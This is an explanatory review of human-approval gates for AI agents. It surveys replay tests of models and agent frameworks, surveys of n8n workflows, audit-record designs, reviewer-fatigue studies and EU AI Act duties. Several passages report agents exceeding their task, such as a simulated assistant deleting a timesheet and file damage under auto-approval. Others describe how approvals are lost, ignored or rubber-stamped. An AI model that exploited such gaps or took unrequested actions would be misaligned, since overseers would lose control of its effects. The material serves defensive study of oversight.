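The systems ran on different tasks, so the table gives only a rough comparison. PolicyGuide seems a poor choice for a retail policy, because it increased the average length of a simulated conversation from 35 to 194 seconds with no clear improvement in the score. A few rules in code would probably serve the shop better, perhaps with a model for the cases that need judgement. The extra time may be worthwhile for telecoms support, where the improvement was large.

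Somebody also has to write and maintain the workflow. Three of the programs that Qiu and colleagues describe are between 87 and 332 lines long. A person working with an agent produced a passing version of more than 90% of 53 workflows within five rounds of discussion, although passing required only one simple test and a reviewer's approval. Some of the remaining workflows had contradictory business rules, which the company had to resolve before anyone could write the program. PolicyGuide generates its graphs automatically, but the researchers still had to check graphs with 389 nodes in total against the policies.

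A fixed workflow also handles unexpected requests less well. Qiu and colleagues found that their approach didn't help with science tasks such as growing plants, where the agent had to discover the procedure for itself. Qi and colleagues concede that a model may be the better controller for open-ended research. In customer service, a verifier can escalate a case too early. PolicyGuide failed 18 of its 160 telecoms runs in the test of procedures, and in ten of those failures the verifier instructed the agent to transfer the customer to a person even though the policy allowed a repair.

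### What simulated customers leave out

Kang and colleagues tested their system with simulated customers, who wait as long as the verifier needs, and did not test it with live ones. A live customer may leave while waiting, or send a second message that changes the request, so the delay could reduce the number of refunds the shop completes.

The mix of requests is also artificial. Nearly half of the airline tasks require a refusal, whereas most people who contact a shop probably have a valid request. A guard that wrongly rejects a small share of valid refunds could therefore do more harm in practice than its benchmark score suggests. The shop would need to measure wrongly rejected and wrongly allowed refunds separately, using its own mix of requests. Uchibeke's contest does not provide a realistic mix either, because its participants, though real people, were all trying to make the agent break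 the rules.

The experiments also don't include a manager. In PolicyGuide, it is the simulated customer who agrees to a change, and in Im's strictest setting, a transfer to a person ends the conversation. Neither study measures whether staff would approve the right refunds or how many customers would still be waiting the next morning.

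## Replay tests and surveys of published workflows

Replay tests include the staff member's approval or rejection, which the benchmark experiments left out. A researcher saves a case at the point where the agent is waiting for a decision, then runs it once with an approval and once with a rejection. The protected action should happen only in the run with the approval. This shows whether staff decisions control what happens, but not whether staff decide well.

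In a November 2026 study, Deng and colleagues looked for failures in three places. The model may never produce the tool call that the reviewer approved. The runtime (the framework code that pauses, schedules and resumes steps) may lose a call that the model produced. The workflow may carry out the protected action regardless of the reviewer's answer.

They judged each run by the business records it changed, such as a cancelled order, and ignored the agent's report of what it had done. If an approved action was missing, they tried it on a separate copy of the records, starting from where the run had stopped. This confirmed that the action was still possible.

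### Approvals that the model leaves unfinished

The model tests covered 100 cases built on the retail tools of τ²-bench and its predecessor. The models received the policy, the customer's records, the conversation so far and the exact details of each proposed action. The program ran every call the models produced, including rejected ones, so only a model's own judgement could prevent a denied effect.

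| Model | Approved cases completed | Rejected cases with a denied effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Total | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

No model carried out a rejected action, but the 95% interval for each model includes true rates of up to 3.7%. At that rate, a shop that rejects 10,000 refunds a year would pay 370 of them.

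The researchers also tested the models under pressure. In some cases the order was urgent, and in others the conversation contained an older, broader consent that no longer applied. The models again respected all 72 rejections and completed all 72 matching approvals. The pressure was milder than in the tests by Kang and colleagues, where simulated customers made false claims.

The seven unfinished approvals had several causes. GPT-6.1-Sol confused the address in a customer's profile with the address on an order. In another case, it cancelled one of two orders, then asked again about cancelling the second, which the customer had already approved. It also reopened two approved address changes. Claude Haiku 5.5 twice asked for unnecessary or further confirmation, and once lost track of an approved exchange that it had to complete later in the conversation.

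In the remaining case, GPT-6.1-Sol asked the customer to consent to a price difference on an exchange. That may have been right, because the customer had not agreed to the new price. Deng and colleagues count the case as unfinished but distinguish it from a clear omission, so not all seven cases are mistakes.

They then ran another 3,300 approvals with five versions of the prompt. The models left 68 unfinished, or about 2%.

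| Prompt | GPT-6.1-Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 474 of 500 | 494 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| Restates exactly which action has approval | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 144 of 150 |
| Words the "yes" more clearly, without restating the action | 138 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Adds a summary card of the action | 144 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 148 of 150 |
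| Original plus a ledger of approved and completed actions | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |

The first row covers all 100 tasks and the other rows cover a random 30 of them, so the rows are not directly comparable. On the same 30 tasks, restating the action raised GPT-6.1-Sol's result from 142 to 150 of 150, but the whole gain came from three tasks. If the new wording made no difference, three changed tasks would all change in the same direction a quarter of the time (2 × ½³ = 0.25).

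There is equally little evidence for the ledger, but it was the only prompt that left nothing unfinished with any model. It also addresses the likely problem, that the model has to keep track of what it still has to do for the customer. In the refund graph the model doesn't have to keep track of this, because the execute node sends the stored tool call.

### Approvals that the runtime loses

Storing the call helps only if the runtime later executes it. To test this, Deng and colleagues kept the proposals, decisions and business records fixed and varied how each framework handled the approval.

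In Google's ADK, the problem came from handling several approvals at once. Since version 1.10.0, ADK has tried to run a model's requested tools in parallel. Google's *Increase tool performance with parallel execution* describes three two-second tools finishing in about two seconds instead of six. If each tool needs confirmation, several confirmations can be pending at the same time.

Deng and colleagues tested ADK 2.14.0 with three models on three tasks, each with two order cancellations to approve. The replies arrived one after the other, in parallel but separately, or together in a combined reply. When the reviewer approved both cancellations in a combined reply, ADK carried out only one. This happened in every task with every model. ADK lost no cancellations with either of the other methods.

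In the shop, a staff member might approve the refunds for the coffee machine and the grinder together by pressing one button. The session would contain two requests and two approvals, but the customer would receive only one refund. The fault is in the step that combines the replies. The runtime has to match each reply to its own pending call and keep count of the calls still to run. Until a team has tested its own version of ADK, it would be safer to send each reply separately.

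The researchers replayed saved proposals in LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, another agent framework, as a control. The approved work completed in all 36 runs with GPT-6.1-Sol and all 36 with DeepSeek. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it completed in all 18 valid runs and 12 follow-up runs in each framework. Saving sessions in a database caused no further losses, which suggests that storage wasn't the problem. These small tests don't show that LangGraph handles every combination of pauses and parallel branches.

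CrewAI had a different fault. In CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows*, the developer attaches a request for feedback to a step. If the reviewer answers through another system, such as Slack, the flow pauses, CrewAI saves its state automatically, and the application later resumes the flow with the reviewer's answer. Other steps "listen" for earlier steps to finish, and a step that waits for several parallel branches is called a join.

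Deng and colleagues tested CrewAI 1.15.37 with 42 proposals from the retail tasks. After a pause at a parallel join or a router, CrewAI recorded the approval but did not reschedule the approved step. It omitted 336 of 672 approved effects. All 672 rejections worked, as expected with a fault that causes steps to be skipped.

Suppose the shop's payment step waits for both a stock check and a manager's approval. The fault would look like this:

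| Moment | Data in the saved state | Work still on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The stock check finishes | Stock result | Payment, once the approval arrives |
| The run pauses for the manager | Stock result | Payment, once the approval arrives |
| The manager approves and the run resumes | Stock result and approval | Nothing |

The data survives, but the runtime loses the record that a payment is still due. CrewAI documents an object meant to hold everything needed to resume a paused flow. Its fields identify the flow and describe the paused step, including its output and the question for the reviewer, but they do not list any other steps that were waiting at the time.

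The researchers repaired a copy of CrewAI's source code. They restored the record of unfinished joins and made the runtime finish handling parallel branches and routers after a pause. With both changes, all 672 approved effects happened. The researchers applied the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

The 50% loss seems to depend on which flows were tested, so it should not be read as a failure rate for CrewAI. The 336 omissions average exactly eight of the 16 approved runs for each proposal, and the count was the same for GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek. This suggests that the fault occurs every time a flow has a certain shape, and that half of the tested runs used a flow with that shape. The 42 proposals also involved only 37 different actions and 20 customers.

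CrewAI had worked on this part of its software before the version that failed. CrewAI (2025) listed improvements to resuming steps in flows with human input, and CrewAI (2026) listed a June fix for steps that failed to restart in repeated cycles. Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026), which collects the official notes up to version 1.15.45 of 24 November, contains no later note that mentions the paused join. A related change in version 1.15.41 keeps the outputs of earlier steps when a flow resumes after human feedback, but it addresses lost outputs rather than lost steps.

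Google has also released a newer version, ADK 2.15.1. Neither company appears to have published a reply to the study, so teams should rerun the tests on the versions they use. The underlying problem is not unique to CrewAI. Strands Agents, another framework, lists a fix that stops a join from resuming while a parallel branch is still running. Before that fix, the join could start too early, whereas in CrewAI it never started.

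A lost approval is easy to miss because nothing crashes and the approval is on record. The shop can catch it with a scheduled query for approvals that are more than 24 hours old and have no payment reference. These approvals are the set of pending work, P(τ), from the formal definition, and the set should be empty unless a refund is no longer due.

### Approvals that outlive their conditions

A runtime can also keep an approval for too long. Agno's *Confirmation Required with Multiple Tools* describes how a developer can require confirmation for several tools in one run and cancel individual calls. Deng and colleagues used banking tools from a later extension of the same benchmark to test what happens in Agno 3.1.12 when circumstances change between the confirmation and the call.

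In the first test, a reviewer approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. Before the run continued, another authorised payment left too little in the account to meet that condition. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four approved cases, with each of the three models. In two of the GPT-6.1-Sol runs, the model provider returned an error after the money had moved.

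In the second test, the reviewer approved one transfer, then sent a new message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. Agno executed the first transfer before it processed the new message, again in all four cases with each model. The withdrawal was in the conversation, but the pending confirmation was stored separately and nobody had cancelled it.

Both are versioning faults. In the notation of Deng and colleagues, Agno acted on an earlier decision d₁ after d₂ had replaced it, or on a decision whose conditions C_v no longer held. A runtime needs to rule out both faults immediately before it executes the call.

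The agent also sometimes failed to make the replacement transfer. With DeepSeek, it omitted newly approved work in eight of the 16 runs in this group, compared with two for GPT-6.1-Sol and none for Claude Haiku 5.5. In a third test, the agent handed the remaining approved work to a specialist agent. Approved work went undone in seven runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, one with DeepSeek and none with GPT-6.1-Sol. The researchers had to adapt the procedure for two of the models, so these figures can't be used to rank the three.

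*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, stores the tool name, the parameters and a risk assessment when a call needs approval, and later resumes from that snapshot so that the parameters cannot change. This would stop a 420-euro refund from becoming 4,200 euros, but the saved call can still be the wrong one to make if conditions have changed since the reviewer saw it. The design also lets the agent do other work while it waits, and that work could itself change the conditions.

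*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes EffectMatch, a system that ties an approval to the circumstances in which a person gave it. The application lists the objects the action may change, the permitted changes, and anything that must stay the same. If the relevant state changes, the approval is no longer valid. In one example, a person approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the supplier, so the approval cannot authorise the payment. Each approval also works only once, so a retry cannot pay the invoice again.

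This would catch the banking failure only if the developer had listed the reserve as something to check. The experiments on independent approval relied on task specifications that the researchers wrote by hand, and a business would have to write its own. For the shop, the only condition is that the order must not already have a refund. The payment service should check this and make the payment in a single operation, because otherwise another refund could go through between the check and the payment.

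### Workflows that ignore the answer

The runtime faults mostly affected approvals. To find out whether rejections work in practice, Deng and colleagues looked at n8n, where people build workflows by connecting nodes in a visual editor and publish them as templates for others to copy.

The researchers started from an archive of 5,606 public workflows, of which 267 had one of n8n's built-in waiting steps. They selected 100 with an approval path they could interpret. They then ran, in n8n, the part of each workflow that follows the decision, using the same content for both answers. Simulated services intercepted the emails, posts and payments, so nothing reached the outside world.

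| Stage | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Selected | 100 |
| Both runs finished | 67 |
| The protected action followed an approval | 65 |
| The two runs allowed a fair comparison under the policy | 59 |
| The protected action did not follow a rejection | 55 |
| The protected action followed a rejection | 4 |

The four failures are 6.8% of the 59 comparable workflows (95% interval 2.7% to 16.2%). All four had an approval step on the path to the protected action, so they passed a check that a gate was present. Such a check doesn't establish that anything depends on the gate's verdict, as static analysis of the refund graph showed.

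Three of the workflows waited for a reviewer's answer, but no node tested it, so they continued in the same way whichever answer the reviewer gave. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a post on social media. A conditional edge like the one after the refund graph's authorise node would fix this.

The fourth workflow did test the answer and sent rejections down their own branch, but a node on that branch set the record's status to "Approved". Both routes would look correct to a reviewer reading the diagram, because the error was a single value inside one node. When the researchers changed that value to "Pending", the approval still produced the protected effect and the rejection no longer did.

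These mistakes are simple enough for a program to find once somebody knows what to look for. Deng and colleagues provide a tool that searches the rejection paths of n8n workflows for answers that no node checks and for statuses that indicate approval, but it can't catch every other kind of mistake. Running the workflow with both an approval and a rejection is more general, because the test only has to detect the protected action, not why it happened.

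A workflow can also check the reviewer's answer but classify it wrongly. When a CrewAI developer lists possible outcomes such as "approved" and "rejected", a language model matches the reviewer's free-text answer to one of them. The developer can also set a default outcome for reviewers who give no feedback. In one of CrewAI's examples, the default is "approved" and the next step publishes the content, so a reviewer who presses Enter without typing anything publishes it. Elsewhere, CrewAI recommends a safer default, such as asking for a revision. A replay test for the shop should therefore include an empty answer as well as a yes and a no.

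To locate a fault, Deng and colleagues follow the records from the decision to the effect and look for the first mismatch. A missing tool call suggests that the model failed to track the approval. If the model produced the call but the runtime dropped it or used an old decision, the cause is probably scheduling or versioning. A protected effect after a rejection suggests that the workflow proceeds regardless of the answer. The method correctly classified 120 artificial faults and 20 fault-free cases, but the researchers had defined the faults in advance, and real workflows may have several faults at once.

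### How many published workflows have a gate

Most public workflows have no approval step that could fail in this way. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 n8n templates that use language models. Their program followed the edges from each model node for up to six steps, looking for a node that could affect an outside service, and then checked what lay between the two.

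| What the program found | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model output reaches an external action through logic, parsing or validation | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Model output reaches an external action with no such step and no human gate | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A human gate lies on at least one path to an external action | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path from the model to an external action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
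| No model node that the program could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

Model output could reach an external action without a detected human gate in 4,101 workflows (68.32%). Of the 4,268 workflows with any path to such an action, 3.9% had a human gate.

Many of the 4,101 workflows probably don't need an approval node. External actions include messages, web requests and database entries, so the category covers harmless steps as well as payments. One template that Tang and colleagues describe sorts incoming email and writes replies, but saves them as drafts. The user still decides whether to send them, even though the workflow has no approval node.

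The largest group is also more varied than its label suggests, because "logic" covers both steps that tidy up the model's output and strict rules about amounts. In another template, a model reads invoices and fills in the supplier and the amount. Later nodes repair the format, search for duplicates and compare the invoice with a database. Unclear cases go to a person on Slack. These checks can catch a duplicate, but Tang and colleagues point out that they may not detect an amount the model has misread.

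The count of 167 could be wrong in either direction. To avoid mistaking ordinary text for a gate, the program looked for specific node types or phrases such as "wait for approval", so it might not recognise the shop's "await approval" node by its name. It also missed any action more than six steps from the model. It counted a workflow as gated even if only one of its paths passed through a person.

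Tang and colleagues checked 200 workflows by hand and report that the program identified the paths correctly. That supports the counts of connections, but the program did not run the workflows, so the 167 could include a template that requests approval but proceeds regardless of the answer.

One of the better examples has a separate route for when the reviewer doesn't respond. A model improves a submitted text, and the workflow sends it to a reviewer through Slack or email. If the reviewer approves the text, the workflow publishes it. If the reviewer rejects it, it goes to a node that handles rejections, and if there is no response, it goes to a manager. The shop could use the same pattern for refunds.

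Error settings also matter, because an authorisation node that continues after an error could fail open, like the rules that Reddy and colleagues tested. Tang and colleagues found 1,829 workflows that used at least one of n8n's error-handling mechanisms. They counted 2,608 settings that control what happens after a node fails, including settings that let the workflow continue, but only 111 nodes designed to stop the workflow with an error.

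### Templates and deployments

Neither survey shows how businesses run their workflows. Most production workflows are private. People publish templates as examples and tutorials, which often leave out, for clarity, the approvals that a company would add. A company may also require approval in another system, which the template would not show. The surveys also count each template once, however many people use it, and template files contain no record of real runs.

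The replay tests are also limited because Deng and colleagues chose their cases to find faults. For the model tests, they looked for situations where approvals might go wrong. For the n8n tests, they selected workflows with approval paths they could interpret, and 41 of the 100 dropped out before the final comparison. Those 41 may fail more or less often than the rest.

The interval from 2.7% to 16.2% accounts for the small number of workflows but not for how the researchers selected them, so the results do not show that about 7% of businesses with an approval step ignore rejections. Deng and colleagues say that their results identify reproducible faults and do not estimate how common those faults are in deployment.

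A business can measure this more directly for its own workflows by running every workflow that contains a protected action with each possible answer to the approval request, using copies of its records and with payments switched off. For the shop, that means testing at least a yes, a no, an empty answer and a timeout, and then a yes to two refunds at once. The business should also swap the order of the approval and the payment, and repeat all the tests after each framework update.

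## What the records let an auditor and a reviewer establish

A replay test can show that a workflow obeys its reviewers. An auditor usually has to explain one particular payment, months after it went out, from whatever records the shop has kept. Suppose she picks the 420-euro refund for order 7731. She will want to know:

- what the agent proposed
- what the reviewer saw
- who decided
- which version of the policy applied
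- which path the run took through the graph
- what changed outside the workflow

### Four kinds of record

The shop may have four kinds of record to answer her with: the checkpoint history, a trace, an approval log and a receipt from the payment system. A trace is a timed record of every model call and tool call, which developers mainly use to find faults.

| Record | What it establishes about the refund | What it leaves open |
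|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint history | The proposal, both verdicts with their policy versions, the approval, and the order in which the nodes ran | What else the reviewer looked at, and whether the money arrived |
| Trace | What the model read and wrote before it proposed 420 euros, and any errors or retries | Whether the reviewer had the authority to approve |
| Approval log | That someone using a certain account answered "yes" at a certain time | What the "yes" covered |
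| Receipt | That 420 euros went out, when, and to whom | Why |

The auditor and the reviewer can answer most of the questions from the checkpoint history, but only because the nodes write the necessary information into the state. If authorise saved its verdict without the policy version, the auditor would have to work out from dates which limits applied that morning.

An auditor will find it hardest to establish what the reviewer saw. LangGraph saves the order, amount and reason that the node passed to `interrupt`, but the reviewer may also have opened a photograph of the coffee machine and the customer's earlier claims in another window. If the shop has since deleted the photograph, the auditor cannot tell whether the approval was reasonable.

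The records also need a shared identifier. The refund workflow builds its payment key from the run's thread ID and the order number, so the auditor can start from the receipt and find the run. Without that key, she would have to match records by time and amount, which fails if the shop paid two refunds of 420 euros that morning.

### Why "Alice approved" cannot authorise a payment

An approval log can be accurate and still be no use for deciding whether to pay. Suppose it contains the entry "Alice approved", and the repair node then changes the refund from 420 to 510 euros. The entry is still true, but Alice never approved 510 euros. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an entry doesn't identify what she approved, the path the approval covered or the policy version. Deciding whether to pay requires a condition that a program can test against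 the pending action, which a record of past events doesn't provide.

They also explain why agents make this gap more serious. Before agents, the person who approved a code change on GitHub usually held the login session used to merge it. Now an agent may hold the credential while a person reviews the change elsewhere, and the merge can go ahead without that person's approval.

Their design makes the approval part of the workflow and checks it immediately before an irreversible action. They describe it for code changes, but it would handle a refund in much the same way:

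1. A transaction manager, which is separate from the agent, fixes the policy version at the start. It also notes the current end of the ledger, an append-only list of decisions to which the system can add entries but whose entries it cannot change.
2. A validator examines the workflow's plan and determines which approval each path to the payment requires.
3. The reviewer sees an evidence snapshot, which is the exact set of evidence the policy demands. The system stores each item under a hash, a short code calculated from its content. Changing the content changes the hash.
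4. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the refund. The system adds a record to the ledger with the decision, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the time, the policy version, and hashes of the evidence and the approved refund.
5. The runtime produces an executed-path witness, which lists the nodes and edges the run actually followed. The language model never supplies this list.
6. An adapter, the only component that holds the payment key, checks the record and makes the payment.

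The adapter pays only if four conditions hold:

1. **Coverage.** The path in the witness exists in the validated plan and includes a completed approval of the type that this path requires.
2. **Pinning.** The decision belongs to the policy version and ledger position that the manager fixed at the start.
3. **Identity.** The refund about to go out has the same hash as the approved refund. If the reviewer edited it, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter uses the result.
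4. **Safe reuse or automation.** If an earlier decision or an automatic rule took the place of a new review, that substitution passes its own checks.

The 510-euro refund fails the identity condition. An approval from another branch of the workflow fails the coverage condition, even if it is genuine and came from the right person.

The fourth condition allows the system to reuse a decision only if the policy version is the same, the evidence is equivalent, and the earlier reviewer's authority still meets the current requirement. The system then writes a new record that points to the original decision. That record cannot be the source for another reuse, so the auditor never has to follow a chain of copies.

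Bindschaedler and colleagues compared the design with existing tools. GitHub's branch protection ties an approval to the state of the code but not to a fixed set of evidence, a policy version or a path. Permission prompts in programming agents can stop a command but leave no record that a later check can use. None of the tools met all four conditions without extra configuration.

If a manager lowers the refund limit while a refund waits overnight, pinning means the design as described will check the refund against the old limit. This makes the record easy to audit, but it conflicts with the shop's own authorise node, which applies the current policy after the wait. The shop could keep the record easy to audit and still apply the current policy by cancelling and restarting waiting transactions whenever the policy changes.

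The evidence snapshot can preserve the photograph if the policy lists it as required evidence, but not something the reviewer looked up in another window. The adapter cannot guarantee that the payment arrives. If the payment system fails after the approval, the adapter retries with a key derived from the approval record, much as the refund workflow does with its own payment key.

### Replaying 271,035 past decisions

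Bindschaedler and colleagues then tested whether they could reconstruct such records from public data. They converted 271,035 past cases from three sources: GitHub users reviewing code changes by agents, translators correcting machine translations of Wikipedia articles, and writers responding to suggested text.

They also estimated how many reviews the system could have skipped. In one setting, it reused an earlier decision whenever a new case exactly matched an old one on a chosen set of details. In the other, it also applied automatic rules. One rule skipped review for documentation-only code changes, and another for short translations on low-risk subjects that passed basic checks. They counted a disagreement when the actual review had ended differently.

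| Source | Cases | Reuse only: reviews skipped | Reuse only: disagreements | Reuse and rules: reviews skipped | Reuse and rules: disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

All the percentages are shares of all cases. The writing suggestions had no automatic rule, so their two settings give the same result.

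When the translation rule skipped a review, the outcome differed from the translator's about 63% of the time. The ledger records the rule behind each decision, so the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to the translation rule. This is a good reason to record why a workflow skipped a review. However, the translation test had only one such rule, so the cause was easy to find, and the researchers concede that an ordinary approval system might have revealed it too.

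A disagreement is not necessarily a mistake, since a translator may polish a sentence that was already correct. But matching cases on the wrong details can cause real errors. Writing suggestions were matched on their preceding text, prompt template and policy version, but not on the suggestion itself, which may explain some of the disagreement. For refunds, the shop would have to include the order number in the match, so reuse would almost never save a review.

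The researchers also recalculated the hash of every stored item, and it matched the original in all 252,386 cases that had one. This confirms that the stored content was intact, but it does not confirm that a reviewer had seen it. Their plan validator made no mistakes on 999 artificial plans, some with missing or misplaced approvals. Those plans had no loops, so a developer would have to unroll the refund graph's loop from await approval back to authorise before using the validator.

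The main limit is that nobody tested the design in a working approval system. The public data contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers invented credentials to test the authority check. The replay shows that developers can build much of the record from data they already have, but not that the design would stop more wrong payments than GitHub's existing protections or help an auditor find the cause of a wrong payment sooner.

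### Records that block and records that observe

The adapter uses its record to block an action, but many records an auditor receives only describe what an agent did. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of record. In this system, a "runner" is the program that carries out a task, and a "lease" assigns the task to one runner for a limited time.

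| Record | What it establishes | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to create work | The sender may submit this task | Can block it |
| Lease | Which runner currently holds the task | Can block it |
| Approval and its scope | Which exact action a person allowed | Can block it |
| Heartbeat | The runner reported recently | Observes only |
| Alert from the command monitor | A suspicious command has run | Observes only |
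| Receipt | The outside service made the change | Observes only |

The first three block an action only on routes where the software checks them before acting, so a lease in a database doesn't stop a program that never looks it up.

A blocking check can also be too broad. One of AZOWL's checks on direct commands approves a category of action, and in a test it accepted a different target in the same category. In the shop, an equivalent approval for "refunds" would let the agent pay 420 euros on another order. The auditor would find an approval, and the check would have worked as designed.

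Hong compared AZOWL with a LangGraph application by running each system once under each of 14 conditions, for a total of 28 artificial runs. When a delivery address changed after approval, neither system sent anything to the new address. The LangGraph application needed its own code for some checks that AZOWL already had, but it gave the same protection.

Another test shows why the auditor needs the receipt as well as the shop's own records. An outside service made an approved change, but the experimenter stopped the worker before the confirmation reached it. The shop's equivalent would be a refund that has reached the customer but has no result in the workflow. Neither system made the change twice. Both found the receipt with one query if the service allowed a search by the original operation's identifier, and otherwise stopped and left the case for a person.

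These runs changed only mock services, and one run per condition is too few to reveal occasional failures. The only task Hong traced on a real computer, from the request to a verified receipt, was read-only. There is therefore still little evidence that such records are enough to explain an actual payment.

### Whether the reviewer's decision is informed

A record can be complete even when the decision was careless. A reviewer who approves the refund without reading it leaves the same signature, hashes and receipt as one who studied the photograph. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

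Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern safe commands. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, and the testers didn't know which behaviour the study measured.

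Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also leaves out how often each side would have blocked a safe command. Even so, a detection rate of 13.6% is low enough that the shop should not assume its staff will notice a bad refund. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

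Fatigue is probably not the whole explanation, because people also approve unrequested actions in short sessions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. In sessions of about 11 minutes, they supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 unrequested ones (40.3%). Some of these actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 participants allowed. But 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

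Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. The group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed each action individually (95% interval 8 to 32). Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later without random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Still, fewer prompts did not make these participants more selective. The shop's absolute ban on agent refunds above 1,000 euros is safer in this respect, because those refunds never reach a tired or hurried reviewer.

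The content of the prompt also seems to matter. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested requests that looked harmless until the reviewer knew what had happened earlier. In one case, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

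Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. They used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
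| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

When reviewers saw more information, they approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took longer and rejected a few more safe ones. The further gain from reorganising the facts is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the new screen, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The new screen also gave no improvement when the problem depended on several earlier steps. The shop's prompt should at least show earlier refunds on the same order, because without them a repeat of "refund 420 euros, arrived damaged" looks as reasonable as the original request.

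Poor approval prompts also contribute to problems outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports involving agents and files. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` is approving whatever code that file contains.

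More detail does not always help a reviewer. In three studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people missed errors in step-by-step records of an agent's work. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected results but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An auditor therefore can't treat a reviewer's confidence or activity as proof of a good review.

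Reviewers may also approve agents' work more readily as months pass. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by agents on GitHub, using 11,429 reviews over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

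Reviewers may have approved more code with fewer comments out of habit, but the agents also received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. If the code improved, the change in reviewing was reasonable. Bindschaedler and colleagues took their GitHub cases from the same data collection, so some of the human decisions they used as a standard may have come from reviewers who were checking less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust.

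These experiments don't give one error rate that the shop can apply to its own staff. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had nothing to do except review requests, half of which were unsafe. A shop where bad refunds are rare is probably closer to Anthropic's test, which had one dangerous prompt among many safe ones. The shop could measure its staff's error rate by occasionally adding a test refund that they should reject, with the payment switched off. The audit record could also store how long each case was open and how many others the reviewer had handled that day.

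### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to monitoring of its operation by the organisation that uses it.

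For most systems, Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, but it does not list the fields a log must contain or mention policy versions, evidence snapshots or execution paths. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must record at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

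Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Approvals that staff give without reading the request would be weak evidence of effective oversight, but the article sets no maximum error rate for reviewers. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

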